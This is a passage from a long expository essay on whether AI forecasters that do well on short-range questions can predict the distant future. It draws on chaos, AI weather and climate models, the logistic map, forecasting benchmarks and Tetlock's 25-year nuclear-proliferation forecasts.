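This failing may be part of the reason AI models forecast so well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both the failing and the accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without simulating the storms, so it avoids the errors that would grow from them. To test this, they trained networks on a simplified system of slow and fast variables. A network trained only on infrequent snapshots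 of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the real system's. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. Forecasts were skillful for up to 9.3 days with 24-hour time steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps, though the 1-hour version's errors grew more like those in physics-based models. Some of the drop in skill may be ordinary compounding error, because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period.

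A weather model's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does little harm to present-day forecasts, because today's measurement errors are large enough to hide it. But a model can be among the best available at ten days and still give a badly wrong estimate of how far ahead prediction is possible. If the minister's AI had a similar flaw, it would not show up in the AI's monthly record.

### Thirty days of skill in hindsight

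In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) question the two-week limit. They point out that the figure originally came from a 1966 report, which extrapolated from a simple model in which errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, a criticism Lorenz later accepted.

Their own evidence comes from the AI weather model GraphCast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to improve the fit. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors and reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill to day 33 and met a common standard of usefulness until day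 27.5.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. The same method works at any horizon in the logistic map. Someone who already knows the values of x from step 20 to step 50 can work out the missing digits of θ and add them to the starting value, changing it by less than one part in a million. The "forecast" is then right through step 50, but the horizon for anyone without those later values is still 20 steps.

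Vonich and Hakim's argument is stronger than this comparison makes it seem. GraphCast does not simulate small-scale motions. If disturbances from those motions overwhelmed the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should let GraphCast follow the real weather for a month. They therefore suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. The average adjustment to the starting state also made physical sense, since it strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests is too weak in the original data.

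The alternative explanation is that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim used the adjusted starting states in Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they investigated this further with ten-day forecasts from 36 dates. Adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 79%, adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%, and fitting a separate model adjustment for each day reduced it by 87%.

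Changing the model produces a good fit in hindsight about as well as changing the starting state does, so such a fit does not show that the starting state was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say these results cast doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit, and they ask where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. The two-week estimate remains better supported, though it also depends on models.

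### Do human affairs have a similar limit?

In 2022 Barak and Edelman extended the weather argument to business and politics. They claim that greater ability to process information brings diminishing returns at longer horizons. Forecast errors grow with the horizon until they match those of a simple rule of thumb, and after that even a very sophisticated forecaster can't beat the rule. They say that outcomes are sensitive to small events and depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict, but they don't say that societies meet the mathematical definition of chaos.

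They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for simple rules but not impossible to answer. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage on these questions, and so to be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman also cite the cognitive test scores of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They take this as a sign that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of ability in which AI excels. But the data show who gets these jobs, not how much better a more able person would do them. Some critics also object that the argument would imply that differences in long-term planning ability hardly matter among humans either.

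The comparison with weather has another weakness. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a limit because they had a good model of the atmosphere and could run it many times from almost the same state. We have no such model of a country and can't rerun a real decade, so we don't know where the limit lies for elections or electricity prices, or how close people already are to it. In the late 1980s, when weather forecasts had skill to seven days, a meteorologist could easily have mistaken seven days for the limit.

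Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the essay. In the logistic map, x always stays between 0 and 1. The possible values spread over that range and settle into a fixed long-run distribution, and information about the starting point disappears. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are different because they have no upper bound that matters on the timescales in question. Both have kept growing without settling into a fixed distribution, so an AI could still plan better than people over long periods.

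Suppose one of the ministry's programmes would make the economy grow by 0.2% a month and the other by 0.3%. After one month, the difference would be barely visible. After 120 months, the economy would be 27% larger under the first programme and 43% larger under the second. A forecaster who could tell which programme would produce faster growth would have an advantage that increased with the horizon.

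Barak replied that one can split the future into a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline describes it best, and over the long run the chaotic part is just noise. Barak added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about functions of yes-or-no variables.

To illustrate such theorems, suppose there are 101 facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a forecaster has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. If the question is whether most of the facts are true, the forecaster will be right about 86% of the time. If the question is whether the number of true facts is odd, the forecaster will do almost no better than a coin toss, because each mistake reverses the answer. If the distant future depends on small events the way the second answer depends on the facts, even a forecaster who makes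 very few errors has no useful advantage.

However, a simple rule can still be hard to find. The growth rate of electricity demand is a single number. One forecaster might take it from the past twenty years, while another expects data centres to change the trend, and it may take a lot of skill to know who is right. Barak's reply works only if ordinary forecasters can find the best simple rule about as well as an AI can.

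Kosoy found the reply not rigorous enough to be persuasive, and answered that the world contains processes that run at different speeds and affect one another. A planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to the fast ones. The ministry, for example, could start with the generating capacity the country will need in year ten, work out when construction must begin, and decide which permits to seek this year. It would need to know only the average weather and electricity price, not their values on any particular day. This works unless a fast event, such as a war or a reactor accident, disrupts the slow processes.

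Kosoy's argument is a good reason to think that chaos alone does not make premise 3 false. It gives weaker support to the minister's conclusion, because the AI's monthly record mostly covers fast processes, such as prices and strikes, rather than slow ones.

### Steering and competing

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay point out that limits on prediction don't always limit what an agent can achieve. People deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and a skilled pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it.

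The logistic map can illustrate this too. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Without correction, a deviation of 0.001 would double at each step and become large within about ten steps. But an agent who can observe and adjust x at every step needs only tiny corrections to hold it near 0.75, and can then forecast step 1,000 with confidence, which no passive observer of an uncontrolled map could do. Similarly, a ministry that can't predict the price of gas might still keep electricity prices steady by building enough storage.

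This kind of control requires frequent observation and the power to act, and it ends soon after either is lost. It is also much harder when other agents work against it. An AI with such control might achieve better long-term results than people, but it would do so by repeatedly correcting its course rather than by foreseeing what would happen in year ten.

Another critic of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an agent often needs to be only one step ahead of an adversary. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy could gain a major advantage, even if neither can forecast the following month. A forecaster who can place very large bets may also profit from a slight edge.

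The value of a small edge depends on the number of rounds and the stakes in each. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them, but only a 52% chance after one. The choice between nuclear plants and wind farms is more like a single bet. If the ministry also had to compete with other countries for fuel, equipment and engineers every month for ten years, a rival with slightly better monthly forecasts could build a large advantage without making a ten-year forecast.

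## Predicting climate without predicting weather

We can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but we can predict that July of that year will be warmer than January. Climate scientists also project how much average temperatures will rise if emissions continue. These are statistical predictions, so the two-week limit on forecasting a given day's weather doesn't apply to them. Much of what the ministry needs to know about the next decade also concerns averages and frequencies, which supports premise 3. But a model can be excellent at forecasting tomorrow's weather and still get the climate wrong, which is a problem for premise 4.

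### Two kinds of predictability

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) defines climate as the statistics of all the states the atmosphere passes through over a long but finite period, and distinguishes two ways of predicting it.

Predictions of the first kind use present conditions to work out what will happen and when. One example is a forecast that next winter will be colder than normal. Since nobody can predict the winter's individual storms, such a forecast has to rely on something that influences the weather but changes more slowly, such as sea-surface temperature. A forecaster who knows that an ocean is unusually warm may be able to predict a wet season without predicting when it will rain. Lorenz suggested that longer averages might be predictable further ahead, perhaps two years for annual averages and twenty years for ten-year averages.

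Predictions of the second kind describe how weather statistics would differ under different outside conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. A scientist can make one without knowing today's weather, but can't use it to tell which years will be hot. It is also conditional, and Lorenz pointed out that it becomes a forecast of the first kind only if someone can predict that carbon dioxide will double.

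The ministry needs answers to both kinds of question. The first kind includes whether demand in ten years will be high enough to justify either programme. The second includes how often the country would run short of power with nuclear plants, and how often with wind farms.

Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, treats both weather and climate prediction as predicting probability distributions. A good weather forecast starts as a narrow distribution and widens until it matches the climate distribution. A change in outside conditions shifts the climate distribution.

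### Frequencies in a chaotic system

The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). No practical measurement of the starting value helps to predict x at step 1,000, but a forecaster can still work out how often x will be above 0.9.

Recall that x = sin²(πθ) and that each step doubles θ. Once the known digits of θ have run out, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Since x is above 0.9 whenever θ is between about 0.398 and 0.602, it is above 0.9 in 20.5% of steps. In general, the share of steps above a value c is

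1 − (2/π) arcsin(√c).

This holds for almost every starting value. The best forecast for step 1,000 alone is the baseline, a 20.5% chance of being above 0.9. For the next 100,000 steps together, the forecast is that about 20,500 will be above 0.9, which will almost certainly be right to within a few hundred.

The 4 in the rule can be replaced with an adjustable number r, which corresponds to the carbon dioxide concentration. The highest value the map can produce is r/4, so lowering r from 4 to 3.9 eliminates values above 0.975, which made up 10.1% of steps at r = 4. Lowering it to 3.6 eliminates values above 0.9. The forecaster can predict these changes without knowing the current value of x. For frequencies without a simple formula, the forecaster can run the map for many steps at each value of r and count. Climate scientists do much the same when they run a model at two carbon dioxide concentrations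 and compare the statistics.

The frequencies don't always change gradually. At r = 3.83, the map settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. It is therefore above 0.9 in exactly a third of steps, more often than at r = 4, even though its highest possible value is lower. A forecaster who knew the rule would discover this by running it, but one who knew only the frequencies at a few other settings and drew a line through them would probably miss it.

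### Accurate steps, wrong frequencies

A learned model only approximates the rule, and even a close approximation can behave very differently in the long run. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained a neural network on 10,000 points from the three-equation system that Lorenz described in 1963. Its average error on 8,000 test points was under 5%. But when they ran it on its own outputs, the long-run distribution of its values differed from the real system's by 18.97, on a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match.

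A second network was trained to match each step and also how a small change in the state alters that step. Its distance was only 0.68, though the two networks were about equally accurate at single steps. Training two other network designs this way also reduced their distances, from 1.36 to 0.14 and from 10.54 to 1.31.

The first network roughly reproduced how fast small errors grow, but not how strongly the real system pulls stray states back towards its usual range. Testing single steps from true states reveals little about this second error.

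The improved training doesn't work for every system. In some systems, a small change to the rule can greatly change the long-run statistics. Park and colleagues trained a model on a map of this kind. The model matched both the steps and their response to small changes, but its long-run statistics were still wrong.

Developers can also train a model on the long-run statistics themselves. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, using a simplified model of the atmosphere with added measurement noise equal to 30% of the system's natural variation. A network trained only on short-term accuracy had an error of 0.215 in its long-run frequencies. When they added a penalty for getting the distribution of expert-chosen quantities wrong, the error fell to 0.057. When a second network learned which statistics to match,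 so that no expert had to choose them, the error was 0.132.

With less noise, the gain was smaller and another measure got worse. At 10% noise, the penalty based on expert knowledge reduced the frequency error from 0.056 to 0.029, but the model's error in the Lyapunov exponent rose from 0.013 to 0.050.

The developers of the minister's AI could try something similar, penalising it when its simulated decades contain too many strikes or too few price spikes. They would need data from enough real decades to know how often these events should occur. Jiang and colleagues also say their method can't handle outside conditions that change over time, and such conditions affect both the climate and the electricity market.

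### Weather models that run for years

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran two-year rollouts of nine AI weather models. All nine can make realistic forecasts for the first few days. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after about 8 days, and GraphCast's after about 9 months. Pangu-Weather's values stayed bounded, but its temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after about 6 months, and it settled into a state that no longer changed with time. Three models, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM, remained stable and kept their seasonal cycles for the full two years.

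Aurora's seasons depend on outside information, because it receives the date as an input. When Lehmann and colleagues gave it the weather of 1 January with the date 1 June, its forecast moved to June weather within days. They also trained a small version of Aurora without the date, which was stable but had no seasons. The date adds little to what the current weather already shows about the next few hours, but Aurora needs it to produce seasons over a year.

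Short-term accuracy was a weak guide to seasonal accuracy. As Lehmann and colleagues trained several small versions of Aurora, the one-step error fell steadily, but it was only moderately correlated with the error in the seasonal cycle. The small versions, with 113 million parameters, matched the seasonal accuracy of the full model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and is better at short- and medium-range forecasts. The version that reproduced the seasonal cycle most accurately used a coarse grid and 24-hour steps.

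Some models now run stably for much longer. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the large-scale movement of air with learned components, completed 22 of 37 attempted 40-year runs. ACE2, a learned model from the Allen Institute for AI, has run for 1,000 years in six-hour steps, which is almost 1.5 million predictions in a row. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model also accurately reproduces global temperature trends over the past 80 years. The model produces tropical cyclones and other familiar weather patterns that nobody programmed in.

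ACE2 is strong evidence that a long chain of learned predictions can work, but its developers did not rely on one-step accuracy. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of ACE2 with the lowest short-range error does not necessarily have the best climate. The paper recommends running long simulations during training and choosing the version with the most accurate climate statistics. ACE2's developers could do this because they had decades of global weather data, with many seasons and storms in each, whereas the ministry has no comparable record.

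### Warmer seas and stronger storms

A climate model has to be right about conditions that have not occurred yet. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models trained mostly on data from 1979 to 2014. Each simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the real sea-surface temperatures. Most reproduced the average climate more accurately than a conventional physics-based model. This comparison favours the AI models, because they were trained on the same dataset used to judge the results. Several of the AI models underestimated the warming after 2014.

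Henn and colleagues then raised all sea-surface temperatures by 2°C and by 4°C. Physics-based models predict that land will warm more than the sea. Three of the eight models implausibly predicted that land would cool, but DLESyM and a version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to the physics-based models. This is some progress, because *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reported that an earlier NeuralGCM drifted over 34-year runs with warmer seas and was probably unrealistic at 4°C.

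One reason for these failures is that models can't use the historical record to separate the effects of causes that changed together. Carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperatures, for example, have both risen since 1979. The organisers of the comparison didn't let models use carbon dioxide as an input, because a model can infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when major El Niño events happened. But without it, the new version of ACE2 didn't reproduce the warming trend that the original had captured.

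Beucler and colleagues describe tests in which ACE2's developers varied the two causes separately. One version, trained on simulations of the historical period, predicted too little warming when given the real rise in sea-surface temperatures with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level. Another version, trained on stable climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide, correctly reproduced a climate with three times today's level, which was not in its training data. But when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, this version's atmosphere reached the new climate in about 90 days. The ocean should have slowed the warming, and the simulation violated the conservation of energy.

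A later version separated the two effects better because its training included simulations from a physics-based model, in which carbon dioxide and sea temperatures varied in many combinations. The ministry has no simulator of a society as trustworthy as that model.

Rare events pose a similar problem for short-range forecasts. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI can predict storms stronger than any it has seen. Sun and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet with and without cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested them on Category 5 storms. According to a 2024 preprint of the same study, all versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the model that had seen no strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Removing strong storms from only one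 region gave more promising results, since the model could apply some of what it had learned from other regions. The minister's AI could likewise learn about reactor accidents from other countries, even if its own country has never had one.

AI models can still be very good at forecasting extreme weather when their training includes similar events. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a global database of past cyclones. Its forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. Record-breaking events remain harder for AI models, as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts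 of record-breaking extremes* reports.

Researchers are also looking for tests that don't require waiting for the future. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a learned ocean model on simulated conditions from 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale climate and its seasons but did poorly on interactions deep in the ocean. Versions with lower mean squared error did not always do better on this test. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) proposes using differences between seasons as a stand-in for climate change, because predicting an unfamiliar season involves a similar kind of shift.

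### Why physics-based models can chain short steps

Despite these failures, physics-based climate models build long forecasts out of short steps. One ocean model that Beucler and colleagues discuss advances 15 minutes at a time, so a simulated century takes about 3.5 million steps. Such a model can't predict what the sea will be like on a given day decades from now, but scientists use models of this kind to study how the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

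Conservation laws are part of the reason this works. Suppose a learned model loses 0.01% of the air's moisture at every six-hour step and nothing replaces it. The loss would be hard to detect in a one-step test, but the air would be 14% drier after one year and 77% drier after ten. A model that conserves moisture exactly can still put rain in the wrong place, but those errors don't remove moisture from the simulated planet. ACE2 is built to conserve moisture and dry air exactly in simulations lasting a century or more.

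Physics-based models also represent outside conditions explicitly. They calculate how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation, and this physics is the same at concentrations no one has observed. Beucler and colleagues therefore propose that any AI climate model should let scientists change each outside condition independently, and that developers should test it in conditions unlike those in its training data.

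Physics-based models have weaknesses too. They give different estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, partly because they can only approximate clouds. Many researchers now combine physical laws with learned components. The CliMA project, for example, uses a learned model of snow inside equations that conserve water and energy. The snow model has a good chance of working in a warmer world because the conditions snow will face there probably already exist today at other latitudes or altitudes.

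This partly supports the minister's argument. A chain of short predictions can contain errors and still get the long-run statistics right, provided each step keeps the right quantities in balance and responds correctly to outside conditions. A more accurate monthly forecaster may or may not be better at meeting those conditions.

### Which social questions resemble climate?

Some facts about society can be predicted for similar reasons. Everyone who will be 35 in ten years is 25 today. A demographer can forecast their number in yearly steps, using a rule much like a conservation law: next year's 26-year-olds are this year's 25-year-olds, minus deaths, plus net migration. Suppose a country has 500,000 people aged 25, of whom 0.1% die each year, and migration adds 2,000 a year. After ten steps, the forecast is about 515,000 people aged 35. If migration unexpectedly stopped at the start of the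 ten years, the forecast would be only about 4% too high.

The ministry can keep similar accounts for its power stations, since next year's capacity is this year's capacity, minus closures, plus completions. It could require an AI forecaster to follow these accounts at every step, which would rule out forecasts in which plants open before they could have been built.

Frequencies can also be predictable when individual events are not. In the earlier grid example, a shortage had a 60% chance after a month with a shortage and a 10% chance after a normal month. Forecasts for a particular month were practically no better than the baseline beyond a year, but the expected number of months with shortages over the decade is about 24, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If new storage raised the monthly chance of a shortage ending from 40% to 60%, the long-run share of months with shortages would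 fall from 20% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%, and the expected total over the decade would fall to about 17. The ministry could compare programmes this way without knowing when any shortage would happen.

A forecaster who estimates the monthly probabilities better will also estimate the ten-year total better, but only if the probabilities stay the same or change in ways the forecaster can predict. The ministry's past months provide good evidence about the 40% but much less about the 60%, which applies to a grid that nobody has built yet.

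The comparison with climate is weakest on this point. Scientists can trust the physics of radiation in a climate no one has seen, but no equally reliable equation describes how households would behave if electricity were nearly free at noon and expensive at night, so a model of the market has to rely largely on past behaviour. Lorenz warned that a formula can fit the available data well but perform quite poorly outside their range. All standard weather observations come from a warm period between ice ages, so the relationships in them might not hold during an ice age. A formula for electricity demand based on data from before electric cars may have the same problem.

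It is also harder to separate a society from its outside conditions. Climate scientists can treat future emissions as given, run a model for each of several scenarios, and leave others to predict which one will happen. Their success doesn't show that anyone can predict emissions, which depend on technology, policy and war. Technology, policy and war are a large part of what the ministry needs to predict. Lorenz noted that even if outside conditions fully determine a system's behaviour, we can't predict the system at long range if we can't predict those conditions.

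Societies may also switch between long-lasting arrangements. Lorenz called a system "almost intransitive" if one set of statistics can persist for a long time and then give way to another, and he mentioned ice ages and the warm periods between them as a possible example. Similarly, a country might have thirty years of a state-run electricity monopoly followed by thirty years of competition. Base rates from the monopoly years would have been reliable for most of that period but misleading soon after it ended.

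Lorenz argued that the easier it is to predict the climate from present conditions, the harder it is to find out how the climate depends on outside conditions. If this decade closely resembles the last, forecasters can predict it well, but they learn little more about other possible conditions from both decades than from one. The ministry's slowest variables, such as the age of its power stations and the size of its workforce, are the easiest to extrapolate, but they also provide the fewest independent cases from which an AI could learn what would happen if policy changed.

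Researchers could test a social forecaster on a past change of conditions, as they tested the ocean model on the climate of 6,000 years ago. For example, they might train an AI only on information from before the 1973 oil crisis and ask it to forecast electricity demand in 1983. They would need many such cases, from different countries and periods, to distinguish skill from luck.

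## How forecasters who do well on short questions do on long ones

The minister trusts the AI's forecast for year ten because its forecast for last month was right. The justification is premise 4, that the skill measured on short questions is the skill a ten-year forecast needs. One way to test this premise is to check how forecasters who do well on near events did on distant ones. A few records allow this check for people, and one covers 25 years. The best AI forecasters have no such record because they matched top human forecasters only in 2026.

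### AI and top forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025. A program generates the other half from datasets. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent than they were over the past year. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

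By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

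The comparison is also indirect. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous Dominus. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's error, and estimates the difficulty of dataset questions from the results of other forecasters whose questions overlapped. The institute warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

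FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Wilson reports that in the summer of 2026, a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the teams were practically tied. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, ahead of every individual bot.

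### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism of the ForecastBench result comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving machines with forecasts people made two years earlier. Those people also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments had shown that teams outperform individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic client order gets at least sixteen, who revise their forecasts as news arrives.

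This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do, but it matters less to whether AI has matched good individual forecasters. The part about the old snapshot doesn't apply to FutureEval, which uses fresh human forecasts. Good Judgment itself praised those forecasts in July, citing Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led by a large margin in every contest, but that margin has now almost disappeared.

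Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems forecast at all or mostly repeat market prices. In the benchmark's main ranking, forecasters see the market's price for each market question. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that comparing a model with a crowd is circular if the model can look up the crowd's answer.

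Dominus measured how useful the market prices are. On the institute's index, where answering 50% to every question scores 50 points, the institute's simple models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry had demonstrably beaten the price, including that of the superforecasters, for whom only 57 market questions had resolved.

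Dominus cautions that an answer close to the price doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. Still, the possibility of copying matters for premise 4, because thousands of people may bet on next month's election while hardly anyone bets on whether a particular reactor will be running in nine years. If part of the AI's short-term accuracy comes from reading prices, it will lose that part on the ministry's long-term questions.

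Good Judgment's evidence of a human advantage is weak. It cites a *Financial Times* comparison in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, giving the 100% forecast a Brier score of 0, but a 92% forecast would have done almost as well, with a score of 0.0064. We can't tell from one such case whether the superforecasters had better judgment or were just bolder. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence, though the forecasts were all made fairly close to the decisions.

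### How far ahead the tested questions reach

ForecastBench's dataset questions have horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, so researchers can't score their three-year forecasts until July 2027 or their ten-year forecasts until July 2034. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that most of the questions resolved by then were those with the shortest horizons.

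The AI systems have an even shorter record. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026. An AI system first outranked the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, exactly 50 days later, which is how long the institute makes new entries wait. If Cassi's entry made its first forecasts on 10 May, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved by the July announcement. 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a second ranking, which a system can join after about ten days. At that point it can have results only from the one-week questions.

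FutureEval's questions also have short horizons. The spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April, and its questions resolved between January and May, so none had a horizon longer than about five months. One was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

The ranking of forecasters can change with the time remaining before an event, even over short periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets at different times before an event. Both generally improved as the event approached. Some models beat the market when more time remained, but the market was the most accurate near the end because traders absorbed breaking news faster. A test in the last few hours would therefore underrate these models. This is mildly encouraging for the ministry, because reading the news quickly is of little use for forecasting year ten.

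There is some evidence that the advantage shrinks at horizons of years. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used language models to combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. One year ahead, the combined forecasts of growth and unemployment were significantly more accurate than a simple average. Two years ahead, the advantage was weaker and often not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the economists' poor two-year forecasts, which gave the models little to work with. An AI forecaster that gathered its own information might not be limited by the economists' forecasts, but it would still have little useful information about distant years.

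Simply comparing scores on short and long questions can mislead, because people ask different things about the distant future. One ForecastBench question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A forecaster could confidently answer no and expect an excellent Brier score, whereas a close election next month might be hard for everyone. Researchers need forecasts of the same events over several periods to learn how accuracy changes with the horizon.

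### Forecasts of the next 25 years

Such forecasts are rare, and most of the old ones that Muehlhauser found are hard to score. An expert who wrote in 1990 that nuclear power faced "growing difficulties" could claim to have been right almost whatever happened. A 70% chance that fewer than ten reactors would open by 2010 could be scored, but to judge the forecaster's skill, a reader would still need to know how likely that outcome had looked to other people at the time.

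Muehlhauser also encouraged the psychologist Philip Tetlock to return to some forecasts Tetlock had collected decades earlier, which avoid most of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe the result in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

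Some participants had made a career of studying the topic, and the rest were highly educated people from other fields. The baseline gave every country the same probability, equal to how often the event actually happened over the period. It was hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
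| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were still ahead at 25 years, with a skill of about 0.5 (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.10) compared with 0.2 for the non-specialists. On average, the specialists had given a 72% chance to the cases where a country became a nuclear power and 9% to those where it did not. The non-specialists had given 52% and 13%. This is good evidence for premise 3, since something about the next 25 years was predictable and some people knew more about it than others.

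On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists at any horizon. Both groups beat the baseline, but their error grew about 2.5 times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise had given no advantage at shorter horizons. The greater overall difficulty of the border questions doesn't seem to explain the faster decline, because the baseline's error rose by 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years.

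This partly supports premise 4. Where specialists' knowledge helped them forecast the next five years, it also helped over 25 years. One participant's reasoning from 1997 suggests why. The participant thought that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and worried about South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism seemed too strong for sanctions to work. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Which governments had a weapons programme and felt threatened was relevant at every horizon in the study.

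The minister's AI earned its record mostly on fast-changing matters, such as prices and strikes, where lasting facts like these count for less. The study also selected people for their careers rather than their short-term accuracy, and at five years the two groups' nuclear scores were too close to identify the better long-range forecasters. Only one of the 42 five-year questions, about Pakistan, had turned out positive.

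Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. All the nuclear events happened in three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had no option between 0 and 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A sceptic can argue that, for that reason, the nuclear result is an isolated case of predictability, and the results on the border questions partly support this view.

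### Adding up small risks

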